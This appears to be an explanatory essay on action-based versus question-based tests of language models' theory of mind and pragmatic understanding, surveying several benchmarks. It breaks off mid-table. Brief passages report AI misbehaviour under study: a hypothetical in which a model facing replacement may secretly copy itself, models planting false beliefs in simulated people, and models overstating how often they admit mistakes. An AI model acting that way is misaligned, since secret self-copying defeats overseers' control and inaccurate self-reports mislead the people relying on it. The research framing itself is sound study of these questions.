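# Judging language models by the actions they choose instead of the answers they give

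## Answers, actions and what each can show about a model

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and researchers have learned most of what they know about its abilities by asking it questions. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items given to every model in the same form so that scores are comparable. In a question-answering benchmark, the items are questions about facts, texts or situations. The benchmark's makers write an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match it. Over the last few years, a number of researchers have argued for tests that instead place the model in a situation and score what it chooses to do there. Most of their examples are social situations in which somebody has to act on what somebody else knows, believes or wants.

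### One situation in five formats

Take a case adapted from *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* by Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023). Anne sets off for the office to fetch her backpack. The backpack is in the kitchen, and her friend Tom knows it. A tester can turn this scene into a test item in at least five ways:

- A belief question: where does Anne think her backpack is? The key holds one answer, the office.
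- A prediction question: where will Anne go to look for it? The key again holds "the office".
- An advice question: what should Tom do? The key holds something like "tell Anne that the backpack is in the kitchen".
- A choice from a list: the model takes Tom's place and picks one of several actions, say telling Anne where the backpack is, walking to the office with her, or carrying on with his lunch.
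- A simulation: the model controls Tom in a simulated building, where it can move, look into rooms and send messages. Anne walks on to the office unless somebody stops her, and a program checks at the end whether she has her backpack.

All of them rely on the same reasoning. Anne has a goal, but her false belief about where the backpack is will keep her from reaching that goal. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use that knowledge. The classic test of it is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known version in 1985. In it, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and another girl moves the marble to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes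 back. To answer correctly, the child must reason from Sally's belief and point to the basket, even though the child knows the marble is in the box.

To answer this question, the child predicts what Sally will do, and psychologists read the prediction as evidence of what the child thinks she believes. The child has no part in the story. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys on this point. In one, 17 of 23 classic measures of theory of mind cast the person being tested as a passive observer. The other, from 2023, covered 21 papers on language models, of which 12 cast the model as an observer and three as an active agent.

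*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scales up the observer's format for models. Each of its 2,860 items has a short story, a question and a few options, one of them correct, and the score is accuracy. The best GPT-4 versions of the time trailed a group of graduate students by about ten points overall, but one version beat the students on the false-belief items. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many false-belief stories in circulation, which follow a strict template and are easy to learn from. A high score on a famous task is therefore weak evidence by itself, which is one reason researchers began to look for other formats.

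### What makes a test action-based

The five formats can't be sorted into saying and doing, because a language model outputs only text. When it controls Tom in the simulation, it writes a string, such as a command to send Anne a message, and another program carries out the command. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a scaffold, the surrounding software that feeds the model information about its environment, picks commands out of its text and executes them. The agent repeatedly reads the result of its last action, works out the current situation and names the next action. Most current agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they name the action. Since every stage involves text, the difference between a question and an action must lie elsewhere.

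An action-based test scores which action the model chooses in a described or simulated situation, without asking for the inference behind the choice. The choice from a list and the simulation both qualify. The belief question does not, because it asks for the inference and gives the model no action to choose. The prediction and advice questions don't ask for the inference, but the model answers them with a statement about Anne's or Tom's action and doesn't choose an action itself. The advice question would qualify if the tester replaced "what should Tom do?" with "you are Tom".

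The condition that matters most is whether the wording names the inference. Someone who is asked "where does Anne think her backpack is?" learns from the question that Anne's belief matters, while someone who has to choose Tom's next move must notice this unaided. Published tests do not always separate the two. MindPower, a benchmark for robot agents described in *MindHelper* (2026), includes a task called False-Belief Correction, which is nearly the backpack case because the agent helps a person who is wrong about their surroundings. But MindPower's labels cover the person's beliefs, desires and intentions as well as the robot's decision and action, so a model that works through the whole scheme has considered beliefs before it acts. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) also names a belief, but as a goal. The model has to make one person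 wrongly think, say, that an object is in a certain room, and it must work out for itself what that person has to see or miss.

The definition also depends on whose choice it is. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about whether a shopper will pay for a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, so the model is predicting the shopper's action. Lombardi and Lenci (2025) call for action-based evaluation in *Doing Things with Words*, but their own items are four-option multiple-choice questions about what a character is likely to do next, which are also worded as predictions. Their test arguably still fits the definition, because the model plays the character from the character's own memories, and the simulation then treats the chosen option as the character's act. The prompt in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) addresses the model as a character ("You are Marie"),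 a treasure hunter who may help or mislead another player depending on how she feels about him. If the model misleads him, a tester learns how well it can play someone like Marie, but not whether it would mislead anyone on its own account.

Tests also differ in whether the choice has consequences and where the model gets its facts. In a typical list-based test, nothing happens after the model picks an action, and the story has already supplied every relevant fact. Slater and colleagues let the model move people and objects between rooms over many steps, and what each character believes depends on what that character has witnessed. However, the characters go wherever the model sends them. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full simulation of the backpack case. Its agents share a 3D household, and each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms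 and can send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent has to realise that a partner lacks a fact and use a message to share it before the partner acts on a wrong guess.

The table includes one more test, from *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), in which models chose the next step for agents in household simulators, customer service, web navigation and similar settings.

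| Test | Form of the response | Does the wording name the inference? | Whose action? | What follows from it? | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | one of a few options | usually | a character's, if any | nothing | the story |
| Gu and colleagues, behaviour question | one of two options | no | a character's | nothing | the story |
| Zhou and colleagues | one option from a list of people to help | no | the model's, as helper | nothing | the story |
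| Lombardi and Lenci | one of four options | no | a character's, with the model in the role | the model writes the effects, outside the score | the character's memory |
| Li and colleagues | one option from all permitted actions | no | the model's | nothing, since the state is frozen | the record of earlier steps |
| Slater and colleagues | commands over many steps | it names the belief to bring about | the model's | people and objects move, and beliefs change | the simulation |
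| Juneja and colleagues | commands and messages | no | the model's | the household changes and partners respond | exploration and other agents |

Five of these seven tests are multiple choice, and three of the five meet the definition.

### Is a choice of action just another answer?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue at length that a model that reads a description and returns "option B" has answered a question, even if option B describes an action, so defining a test by actions instead of answers changes very little. They write about safety and criticise what they call questionnaire-style assessments, which include prompts that ask a model to judge an action and prompts that ask what it would do itself. They count even MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which the model picks its moves from short lists, as a questionnaire.

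Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answering a questionnaire prompt differs from acting as an agent in the model's input, its possible outputs, how its environment responds, and the processing in between. In an invented example, the questionnaire version tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it can secretly copy itself. The model must then state whether it will. In the agent version, the model receives the contents of a company workspace: colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival's product, and a cheerful email about an upgrade. Nothing in the workspace mentions an opportunity to copy itself. An agent disposed to do so would first have to notice the opportunity, and a model's questionnaire answer is little evidence of whether it would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their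 reasons preliminary and treat the question as an open empirical one.

*AgentHabit* (2026) provides some evidence for judging models by their actions. It compared 14 models' multiple-choice reports of their own typical behaviour with what the same models did in everyday tasks. In 97.9 percent of responses, the models said they typically hand over complete, usable work, and on average they did so 57.0 percent of the time. These figures are compatible, because a model that usually finishes the job can correctly call this its typical behaviour every time it is asked. The results for admitting mistakes are harder to reconcile, since open admission was the most frequent self-report for all 14 models (tied in one case) but the most frequent observed behaviour for only one.

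The objection is right that the belief question and the choice from a list both end in a few characters of text, but the definition depends on what information the tester leaves out. The belief question includes the information that Anne's belief is what counts. The list of actions does not, or not to the same degree, though an option such as "tell Anne the backpack is in the kitchen" can hint at it. Whether this omission matters is an empirical question. Li and colleagues have unusually clean evidence on it because their factual and action questions use the same interface, with the model choosing among supplied options and seeing the same state each time. If an action choice were only another answer, a model that had all the facts right should rarely choose the wrong action. Yet the six most accurate systems chose the wrong action in 10 to 21 percent of the states where they answered every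 factual question correctly. The action choice may still be an answer, but the factual items do not cover the question it answers.

Sometimes acting only means picking from a list. Li and colleagues studied a recent family of fast models that write no text. Such a model receives a state and a set of options and returns a probability for each option, and ordinary code acts on the result. The options are actions available in that state, rather than distractors invented by a test-writer. One household state had 31 options, which were all the actions the simulator permitted. A multiple-choice test reproduces these models' working conditions fairly closely, except that nothing happens after the model answers.

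This reply shows that a model's choice of action gives information that a factual answer does not, but it does not show that a choice in a three-line story predicts what an agent will do in the setting with the emails and lunch plans. How much this matters depends on what the tester hopes to learn. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves exempt from their criticism any reading of a questionnaire that infers nothing about behaviour in deployment.

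### Understanding, deciding and valuing

Suppose a model in Tom's place lets Anne walk to the office and says nothing. It may have missed that she is mistaken. It may have noticed her mistake but failed to connect it with anything it could do. Or it may have understood the whole situation, including the remedy, and preferred another outcome. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly separate an agent's choices into a belief about the current state, a preference over possible outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. They point out that a fault in any of the three can produce the same behaviour, but each fault needs a different repair.

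A test may measure what a model understands, how well it decides, or what it values, and the correct answers depend on which of these it measures. To score a decision, the tester must first fix the goal. Li and colleagues do this explicitly by giving their models a task. In the simulators, an action is correct if it is the first step of any shortest plan that completes the task, given what the agent has seen so far, so several actions can be correct at once. In the backpack story the goal is unstated, and readers assume that Tom wants to help. If he were hiding a surprise party in the kitchen, staying silent would be the right choice, and he would still need to understand Anne's false belief to make it.

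To test what a model values, the tester leaves the goal open and looks at which outcomes the model picks. There may be no answer key, only a pattern of choices. Some researchers compare these choices (the model's revealed preferences) with what the model says it prefers (its stated preferences). Ability is easy to mistake for values when the action is alarming. Slater and colleagues had models plant false beliefs in simulated people, and GPT-5 did it better than the human participants. This result shows ability, because the researchers had set the goal. They say they have no evidence about when a model would pursue such a goal unprompted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make the same distinction, between capability and propensity, and their objection to questionnaires concerns propensity. Having a model choose from a list of options in a short story is therefore easier to defend as a test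 of understanding than as a test of values, although the model's choice is the same text in both cases.

### Why a correct answer may not be enough

The general argument for scoring actions is that understanding should show in use. Someone who grasps that Anne is wrong about the backpack, and who wishes her well, will tell her. A person who can say what Anne believes can generally be relied on to act on it, so asking people about her belief is an easy way to test whether they would use that understanding. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers have carried this kind of question over to language models without the assumption that justifies it for people, which is that someone who can predict others will use the prediction in deciding what to do. We cannot take this for granted with models. The paper calls predicting others literal theory of mind and adapting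 to them functional theory of mind. If the assumption fails, a correct answer does not show whether the model will use what it has just stated, and testers have to test the use directly.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more general version of the argument, which does not depend on social reasoning. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways, so a few well-chosen exam questions can rule those out and show that a person understands a concept. The same questions are valid for a model only if its misunderstandings take the same forms. Otherwise it can answer them correctly and still lack the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this kind of criticism as more serious than the worry that test questions have leaked into the training data. That seems right, because new questions in the same format would fix a leak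 but not this problem.

The argument needs evidence that models state things and then fail to use them. Okcu and colleagues give three small examples from a grid world, a maze drawn in text. Their model chose to walk into a wall, but when asked separately about the same position, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These examples don't show how often this happens. Juneja and colleagues report rates for seven models, which completed between 3 and 8 percent of the harder half of their household tasks in a single run but averaged 45 percent on questions about what their partners knew. Taken alone, this looks like a very large gap between knowing and doing.

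Results from the easier half of the same benchmark count against so simple a reading, because Gemini-Flash did better there at acting than at answering. It completed 42.5 percent of the tasks but scored only 27.5 percent on the belief questions. An automated task-writer produced both halves from example tasks. Current models had already failed 80 percent of the examples for the easier half and 90 percent of those for the harder half, so the low completion rates partly reflect how the researchers built the test. The direction of the gap between acting and answering can depend on the choice of items, and a single headline figure for it should carry little weight.

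Slater and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison because each of their simulated tasks has a matching question version. On the question versions of the 440 false-belief tasks, the four stronger models scored similarly. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81 percent each, and GPT-5 passed 77 percent. When the models had to act to bring about the same beliefs, Gemini fell to 34 percent, Opus to 36 percent and Sonnet to 48 percent. GPT-5, which had scored lowest on the questions, scored highest here with 80 percent.

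This strongly supports the claim that answers do not reveal what a model will manage to do. It gives weaker support to the idea, often paired with that claim, that acting is the stricter test. GPT-5 passed 62 tasks as questions but failed them in the acted version, and it passed 74 by acting but failed them as questions. A tester who looked only at the questions would have underrated it on those 74. The acted version also tests more than the questions do. A model can take the questions one at a time, but in the simulation it must find a sequence of moves that satisfies every part of the goal at once. Some of the gap between 34 and 80 percent presumably reflects planning skill, but nobody can tell from these scores how much.

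## Testing how an utterance is understood by the listener's next action

Nobody in the backpack story asks Tom for anything. People who want help usually do ask, though often indirectly. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about the listener's ability, yet a listener who says "yes" and stays in his chair has misunderstood it. His next action shows how he interpreted the question. A tester can apply this to language models by describing a situation, adding a remark, having the model choose what the listener does next, and inferring from that choice how the model understood the remark. Lombardi and Lenci built their study on this inference, which rests on a particular view of language.

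### Remarks that ask for something

The philosopher John Searle analysed such remarks in 1975 and called them indirect speech acts. In these, a speaker performs one act, such as making a request, by performing another, such as asking a question or stating a fact. *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension* (Trott and Bergen, 2018) cites an experiment in which over 80 percent of the requests people produced were indirect in some way.

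The philosopher Paul Grice proposed an account of how listeners get from the words to the request. As *I don't Believe they Reason about Beliefs* (Lenci, 2024) presents it, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends the listener to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it mainly because he recognises the intention. A guest who says "It's cold in here" as a request wants her host to realise that she would like the heater on, and to realise it because he sees why she spoke. Grice also argued that people assume others are trying to communicate sensibly, so the host looks for a reason why his guest would mention the temperature. To find one, he has to consider what she knows and wants, which is why researchers use indirect speech acts to test theory of mind.

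In 1986, the computer scientist Terry Winograd described a "conversation for action", in which speaker A asks B for something and both understand what would count as having done it. B can accept, decline or make a counter-offer. A can then accept the counter-offer, withdraw the request or propose something else. Lombardi and Lenci point out that B's options all depend on how B has interpreted A's words. They argue that a remark has a limited number of interpretations, each of which allows a possibly endless set of fitting actions. A listener who takes "It's cold here" as small talk might agree or complain about the landlord. A listener who takes it as a request might turn on the heater, fetch a blanket or explain that the heater doesn't work.

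Some indirect requests require more inference than others. Trott and Bergen call "Can you turn on the heater?" conventional because it follows a set pattern and names the action the speaker wants. Listeners can treat it much like an idiom. "It's cold in here" does not have the form of a request or mention a heater, so the listener must infer both that the speaker wants something and what it is. People read remarks of this kind more slowly. A language model could have learned conventional requests whole, so responding to them correctly is weaker evidence that it can infer what a speaker wants.

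### Asking for the meaning outright

Most tests of this ability ask what the speaker meant. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, gave such a test to seven models and compared them with 374 people. In one item, Nate is heading for the door when his wife gestures towards the full garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The test-taker must choose what she might be trying to convey from four options. The correct answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and the literal one is that she just wants to know his plans. The other two, about inviting friends and spending time with the family, are included to detect test-takers who are matching words or associations.

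The smallest models did no better than chance. The largest did well, in some tasks nearly as well as people, and their errors, like people's, tended to be literal readings. Later models did better still. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a study with 1,907 human participants, GPT-4 models identified indirect requests at or above human level. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* rates models well below people at using language in context as a whole, but the comparison it cites dates from 2024.

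Researchers still use multiple-choice questions about meaning. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) describes READI, a benchmark that offers four possible meanings and asks for the intended one. It adds a picture of the situation and often keeps the remark so vague that the words alone aren't enough to tell what the speaker wants. A model that knows only the phrase should then fail, which is one way to address the worry about learned phrases.

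### The argument for asking about the next action

Lombardi and Lenci chose a different answer. They had already raised the worry in a 2024 talk, *Large Language Models and Theory of Mind*, where they noted that models might pass tests of indirect speech through pattern recognition or knowledge of idioms. The argument behind their 2025 study has four premises:

1. Models may have met the intended meanings of stock phrases in training, and can repeat them without any reasoning about the speaker.
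2. A question about the listener's next action does not ask for the meaning, so a memorised meaning is of less use.
3. The right action depends on who knows what. A tester can keep the phrase, change the characters' knowledge, and so change the right action.
4. A model that chooses correctly under these changes is therefore interpreting the remark in the light of the characters' beliefs.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues partly supports the idea that the phrase alone can supply the answer. They removed the stories from their items, leaving only the remark and the question, and retested the three best models and 30 people. For both models and people, accuracy fell a great deal for irony but much less for indirect requests, where the phrase evidently supplies much of the answer. Since people did not need the story much for these requests either, a model's success without it does not show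 that the model has merely memorised the answers.

Hu and colleagues also doubt that training text teaches these meanings directly, because writers rarely explain what an indirect request means. But writers often describe what happens next. For example, someone says "It's cold in here", and someone else closes the window. Hu and colleagues suggest that models could learn indirect requests from such passages. They don't count the passages, but the suggestion is plausible, and it raises a problem for Lombardi and Lenci. A model that has learned to link a phrase with the action that follows it would have an advantage on questions about the next action. Asking for the action instead of the meaning could therefore make memorisation a greater concern.

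The argument therefore depends mostly on changing what the characters know, which Lombardi and Lenci intend as the control for stock pairs of phrase and action. A model that has only learned that people open windows when asked will choose the wrong action when the listener knows that the window won't open.

Trott and Bergen provide evidence that people interpret a remark according to what the speaker knows. In their experiments, 42 participants read eight short passages in which another character addressed them with a remark such as "It's really cold in this car". The participants always knew of an obstacle, here a broken heater, but had to infer whether the speaker also knew from whether she had been present when it came up. They then chose between two paraphrases of the remark, one a request and the other a literal comment. Participants chose the request 76 percent of the time when the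 speaker was unaware of the obstacle and 30 percent when she was aware of it. In a second sample of 78 people, the figures were 71 and 29 percent, and those who were better at working out the thoughts of characters in a Hemingway story relied more on what the speaker knew.

These results support the third premise, but they show that writing an answer key is hard. Even when the speaker knew about the obstacle, nearly a third of the answers treated her remark as a request. Only about 17 percent of the first group followed the speaker's knowledge without exception, and 19 percent ignored it or went against it. Trott and Bergen also used non-conventional remarks, whereas "Can you open the window?" is a conventional request, and Lombardi and Lenci themselves note that listeners often interpret such phrases in the habitual way.

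Trott and Bergen cite research that raises a further difficulty for the fourth premise. Autistic children often struggle with false-belief tasks, but those in the research understood and complied with indirect requests, sometimes more reliably than other children. So a listener can choose the right action in response to an indirect request without much of the reasoning that the test is meant to detect. Lenci accepts this for conventional requests, where the non-literal reading can be the default. The argument therefore needs situations in which the default response is wrong.

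### Five versions of a broken window

To build such situations, Lombardi and Lenci used Concordia, a simulator that Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model plays each character and also the Game Master, which runs the world around them and is named after the storyteller in *Dungeons & Dragons*. A character chooses an action based on its memories and observations. The Game Master works out what the action does to the environment, records it as an event, and turns it into new observations for the characters. Actions, events and observations are all plain English sentences.

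Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations, each with two characters. The characters share knowledge of certain background facts, and each has private memories: goals, a location, beliefs and randomly assigned personality traits. Each scene ends with one character making a remark that can be taken literally or non-literally. Some remarks are indirect requests, suggestions, refusals or threats, and others are sarcasm, hyperbole or rhetorical questions. The four options for the listener's next action come from different versions of the same scene, so a choice that is right in one version can be wrong in another.

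There are five versions, called tasks in the study. In the main example, the speaker asks "Can you open the window?" and the handle is broken.

| Task | Does the speaker know about the handle? | Does the listener? | Do the memories state what the other knows? | Expected reading | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | request | say that the window can't be opened |
| 2 | yes | no | no | request | try to open it |
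| 3 | yes | yes | no | request, by default | say that it can't be opened |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | request | as in Task 1 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | a real question: can it be opened despite the handle? | one that fits only the literal reading |

Tasks 4 and 5 repeat Tasks 1 and 3 but add second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what someone else believes. In Task 5, the listener knows that the speaker knows about the handle. A request to open the window would then make little sense, so the listener should take the remark as a genuine question.

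Lombardi and Lenci designed the study to meet two criteria that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 for any test of theory of mind. The non-merging criterion requires a test to keep the test-taker's mental state apart from the other person's. Many tests of language models fail it because the model is given the whole story, including everything that any character knows. Concordia avoids this by calling the model separately for each character, and the listener's prompt contains only what the listener knows. The study does well on this criterion, but the separation also causes a problem, because in Tasks 1 to 3 the listener's memories don't state what the speaker believes. Trott and Bergen withheld this too, but they gave their readers a clue by mentioning whether the speaker was in the room. Without such a clue, a listener can only assume what the speaker knows.

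The study is weaker on the mentalizing criterion, which requires that no simpler process be enough to pass. A model could follow the rule of mentioning the obstacle if it knows about it and otherwise doing as it is asked. This rule ignores the speaker's beliefs, yet it yields the expected action in Tasks 1, 2 and 3, and presumably in Task 4. It fails only in Task 5. The expected action changes between Tasks 1 and 2 because the listener's own knowledge changes, and it stays the same between Tasks 1 and 3 even though the speaker's knowledge changes. Lombardi and Lenci recognise that comparing Task 3 with Task 5 is especially informative. Correct choices in all five tasks would be fair evidence that the model had considered the speaker's beliefs, but correct choices in only the first four would not be, even if one action could identify one interpretation.

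### What the model did

Lombardi and Lenci report that the model's accuracy was low for every task and every type of remark, with no clear pattern across tasks and no significant difference between first-order and second-order beliefs. They give the percentages only in a chart. Telling the listener what the speaker knew did not improve its accuracy. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that the model does not reason about beliefs, and that its successes in earlier studies may come from statistical patterns in its training data.

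The low scores are good evidence that this model, in this set-up, could not do what the test asked, but weaker evidence of why. A model that lacked only theory of mind could still have scored well on at least three of the five tasks by following the simple rule about mentioning obstacles. This model's failure on those tasks suggests a more basic problem, perhaps in using the memories in the prompt or in telling the four options apart.

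Memorisation does not fit the results especially well either. A model that had learned to pair "Can you open the window?" with opening the window would do well in Task 2, where trying the window is the right action, and badly wherever the listener knows about the handle. Lombardi and Lenci found no clear pattern of this kind.

However, the study may have too few items to reveal one. It has eight for each type of remark in each task, so a single answer moves a score by 12.5 percentage points. The total number of items is also unclear. Lombardi and Lenci give 40 per task, which matches five categories of eight, but their chart has eight categories. The 40 probably covers only the indirect speech acts, because a related talk, *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models*, lists 40 of those and a separate 24 irony items.

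In the second phase of the study, the Game Master described what happened after the chosen actions. It wrote a sentence describing the event, decided whether the event affected either character, and then described the effects. The same model rated how well each effect fitted the original scene and the action from 1 to 5, and the highest average was 2.11. Two expert annotators checked the ratings, and Lombardi and Lenci report that the model's judgements were closer to human ones when rating effects than when producing them.

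The low ratings show that the simulated worlds often stopped making sense, but the simulator may have caused part of the problem. In one example, the notes contained a character's belief about his sister, but the Game Master left it out when condensing the scene into an event sentence. The later steps then worked from the shortened version. Even a model that understood the scene perfectly would go wrong if an earlier summary had left out a fact it needed. The ratings are also partly circular, as Lombardi and Lenci admit, because the same model wrote the effects and graded them.

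Another limitation is that the study tested only one model. The abstract refers to GPT-4, but the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in November 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

No one gave the action items to people either. Lombardi and Lenci had tested 360 people on related items, as Lenci describes, but those participants answered questions about meaning. Given how much Trott and Bergen's readers disagreed, some of the expected actions might not be what most people would choose. Task 5 is the most doubtful because if both people know the handle is broken and one still says "Can you open the window?", many listeners might take it as a request to try anyway.

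Related work on meaning includes a control that would improve the action study. Lenci describes asking models the same question with the story about the characters' beliefs, with a neutral story, and with no story. If the answers hardly change, the model is not using the beliefs, even if it scores well. From such experiments, Lombardi and Lenci conclude in *What Do You Mean?* (2025) that models sometimes decode a speaker's intention, but not by reasoning about beliefs. The same comparison in a test of actions would show which choices the phrase alone produces.

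Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *ToM in LLM is not ToM, but a Pragmatic Effect*, trained versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on examples of language use in context. The models' theory-of-mind scores rose substantially, although the training had no explicit supervision about beliefs. Learning to interpret remarks may teach a model something about minds, or theory-of-mind benchmarks may measure skill with language, as the title suggests. If the second explanation is right, a good score on a test of indirect speech or theory of mind is poor evidence that a model reasons about beliefs.

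### Newer tests that change the speaker or the wording

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. Like Lombardi and Lenci, they object to metalinguistic judgements, in which a model states what an utterance means instead of using it. In their game, Build What I Mean, a model receives building instructions and replies with the colours and coordinates of blocks instead of choosing from a list of actions. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For instance, after "Stack three blue blocks", the speaker may ask for "two blocks" more, and the natural inference is that these should be blue too.

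The models build structures from two speakers' instructions. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when the context supplies it, so the natural inference is right all 12 times. With Literal Lisa, it is right 4 times out of 12. The models see the intended structure after each attempt, so they can learn whose omissions to trust.

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Before building, the model may ask one question, which loses 5 points and always gets a correct answer. Asking and then building correctly therefore earns 5 points. Guessing with probability *p* of being right earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average. Asking is better when this is less than 5, that is, when *p* is below 0.75. A model that has understood its two partners should never question Pia and should always question Lisa about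 her incomplete instructions. Over 12 such instructions from Lisa, always asking earns 60 points and always following the natural inference loses 40. With Pia, always asking also earns 60, but trusting her earns 120.

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three built more than 95 percent of the fully specified structures correctly, and with Pia they made the natural inference in about 89 to 98 percent of the incomplete cases, without any examples to learn from. In a version where they rated their confidence instead of asking questions, their ratings reflected that Lisa was less reliable. But when they could ask questions, they did so inefficiently. Their mistakes included asking too often regardless of who was speaking, and guessing when they should have asked.

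This is better evidence than the window study provides, because the models demonstrably understood the instructions and got feedback they could use to learn about each speaker. But the confidence ratings and the questions come from separate experiments, so no model rated its confidence and decided whether to ask in the same session. Bila and colleagues also picked the three models partly because their confidence had dropped on ambiguous instructions in a pilot, and left out two others whose confidence had not changed, so the finding that models notice an unreliable speaker may not extend to models in general. The game also does not strictly require theory of mind, because a model could play it perfectly by counting how often each speaker's omissions had misled it, without forming any view of what Lisa believes or intends. It is still a useful test of whether a model adjusts its interpretations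 to a particular speaker.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) varied the wording of requests for the same task, whereas Lombardi and Lenci varied the situation around the same remark. It tested assistants that search a user's email and agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Indirect wording lowered performance more consistently than any other change in style. On the benchmarks with tools, indirect and formal wording mainly caused agents to leave out required actions. These failures occurred in the kind of work people give to agents, and they suggest that an agent may fail to carry out indirect requests even if it answers questions about them well.

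The size of the effect is uncertain. In one benchmark, only 64 of 90 tasks had an indirect version that passed the researchers' checks. In another, a concise rewording meant as a neutral comparison lowered the score by 9 points, so some of the loss may come from rewording itself. An agent that leaves out a required action may also have missed the request, or understood it and failed at a later step. *Lost in the Request* therefore recommends that testers check what the agent retrieved and executed at each step, and count missing actions separately from actions nobody asked for.

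## The argument that a question gives the inference away

The question "Where will Sally look for her marble?" points a model towards Sally's belief, while a person watching her look for it has to notice without help that her belief matters. If models can reason about beliefs but often fail to notice when they matter, their scores on such questions overstate how well they can use that understanding when nobody points them to it.

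There is good evidence that questions help models in this way and that scores fall without that help. It is less clear that the missing help causes the fall.

### How much the wording reveals

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps. A person first decides whether to reason about other minds, and how deeply. (What Mary thinks is one level deep, and what Mary thinks John thinks is two.) The person then works out what the beliefs are. Wagner and colleagues argue that benchmarks for language models test almost only the second step, because the questions already show that the model should reason about other minds, and how deeply.

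One test of this argument used 100 questions from each of two difficult benchmarks, HiToM and FANToM. Models had to say how many levels of belief each question required, rather than answer it. GPT-4o was right 92 percent of the time on HiToM and 86 percent on FANToM, or 100 and 92 percent when it reasoned step by step. Its scores were the same with or without the story, so the question contained everything it needed to identify the number of levels.

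The task was easy, since the prompt explained how to count levels and gave examples, and a model could do well by counting verbs such as "thinks". But this supports the argument, because a test-taker who can find the right depth by counting verbs does not have to decide how deeply to reason. Wagner and colleagues did not test how models would do if they had to choose the depth themselves. They recommend tests in which the model takes part in an interaction and reasoning about minds is sometimes unnecessary.

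The argument also assumes that people notice what others believe without being prompted, which is only partly true. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) discusses a theory that people have a fast, automatic way of keeping track of other minds and a slow, effortful one that they use less often. Someone who helps Sally may do so out of habit, without thinking explicitly about what she believes. A fair test should therefore compare a model with people in the same situation, not with an ideal observer who considers everyone's beliefs.

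### Thinking for Doing

Zhou and colleagues called their 2023 test Thinking for Doing, and they describe its difference from a question-answering benchmark in terms of probabilities. A question asks the model to estimate

P(inference | observations, question),

where the question specifies which inference it wants. Their test asks for

P(action | observations, task),

where the task mentions only the action. The inference is still needed, but it is a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes or asks for. By the ordinary rules of probability, the second quantity is a sum over all the inferences the model might draw:

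P(action | observations, task) = Σ P(action | inference, observations, task) × P(inference | observations, task).

Whether a model chooses the right action depends partly on how likely it is to draw the relevant inference without being asked, and how likely it is to act on that inference once drawn. According to the argument from unprompted inference, a model may be very likely to draw the right inference when a question asks for it, but much less likely when it is given only a task. A low action score alone doesn't establish this, because the model may have drawn the inference and then failed to use it.

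To compare the two quantities, Zhou and colleagues converted about 500 stories from ToMi, a benchmark of false-belief stories written from templates. In one story, Owen believes a suit is in the cupboard, but Nathan has moved it to a basket. ToMi asks where Owen will look for the suit. The converted version adds that Owen and Nathan both plan to use the suit soon, and asks who would benefit most from receiving helpful information. The options are the characters' names and "None of the above". Both men have the same plan so that a model can't answer correctly just by picking the only character who has one.

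People found this easy. Twenty raters with no special training or example answers judged around 80 of the converted items. At least 17 raters agreed on each item, and at least 19 agreed on more than 90 percent of the items. The models, which date from the summer of 2023, did much worse. GPT-4 scored 93 percent on ToMi's questions but 50 percent on the converted items.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would score 50 percent on the original questions and 26 percent on the converted ones. A standard correction assumes that a test-taker knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest, with probability *c* of guessing right. The expected score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For GPT-4, *k* is (0.93 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.86 on the original questions and (0.50 − 0.26)/0.74 = 0.32 on the converted ones.

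| Model | Score on questions | Score on actions | Questions, corrected | Actions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
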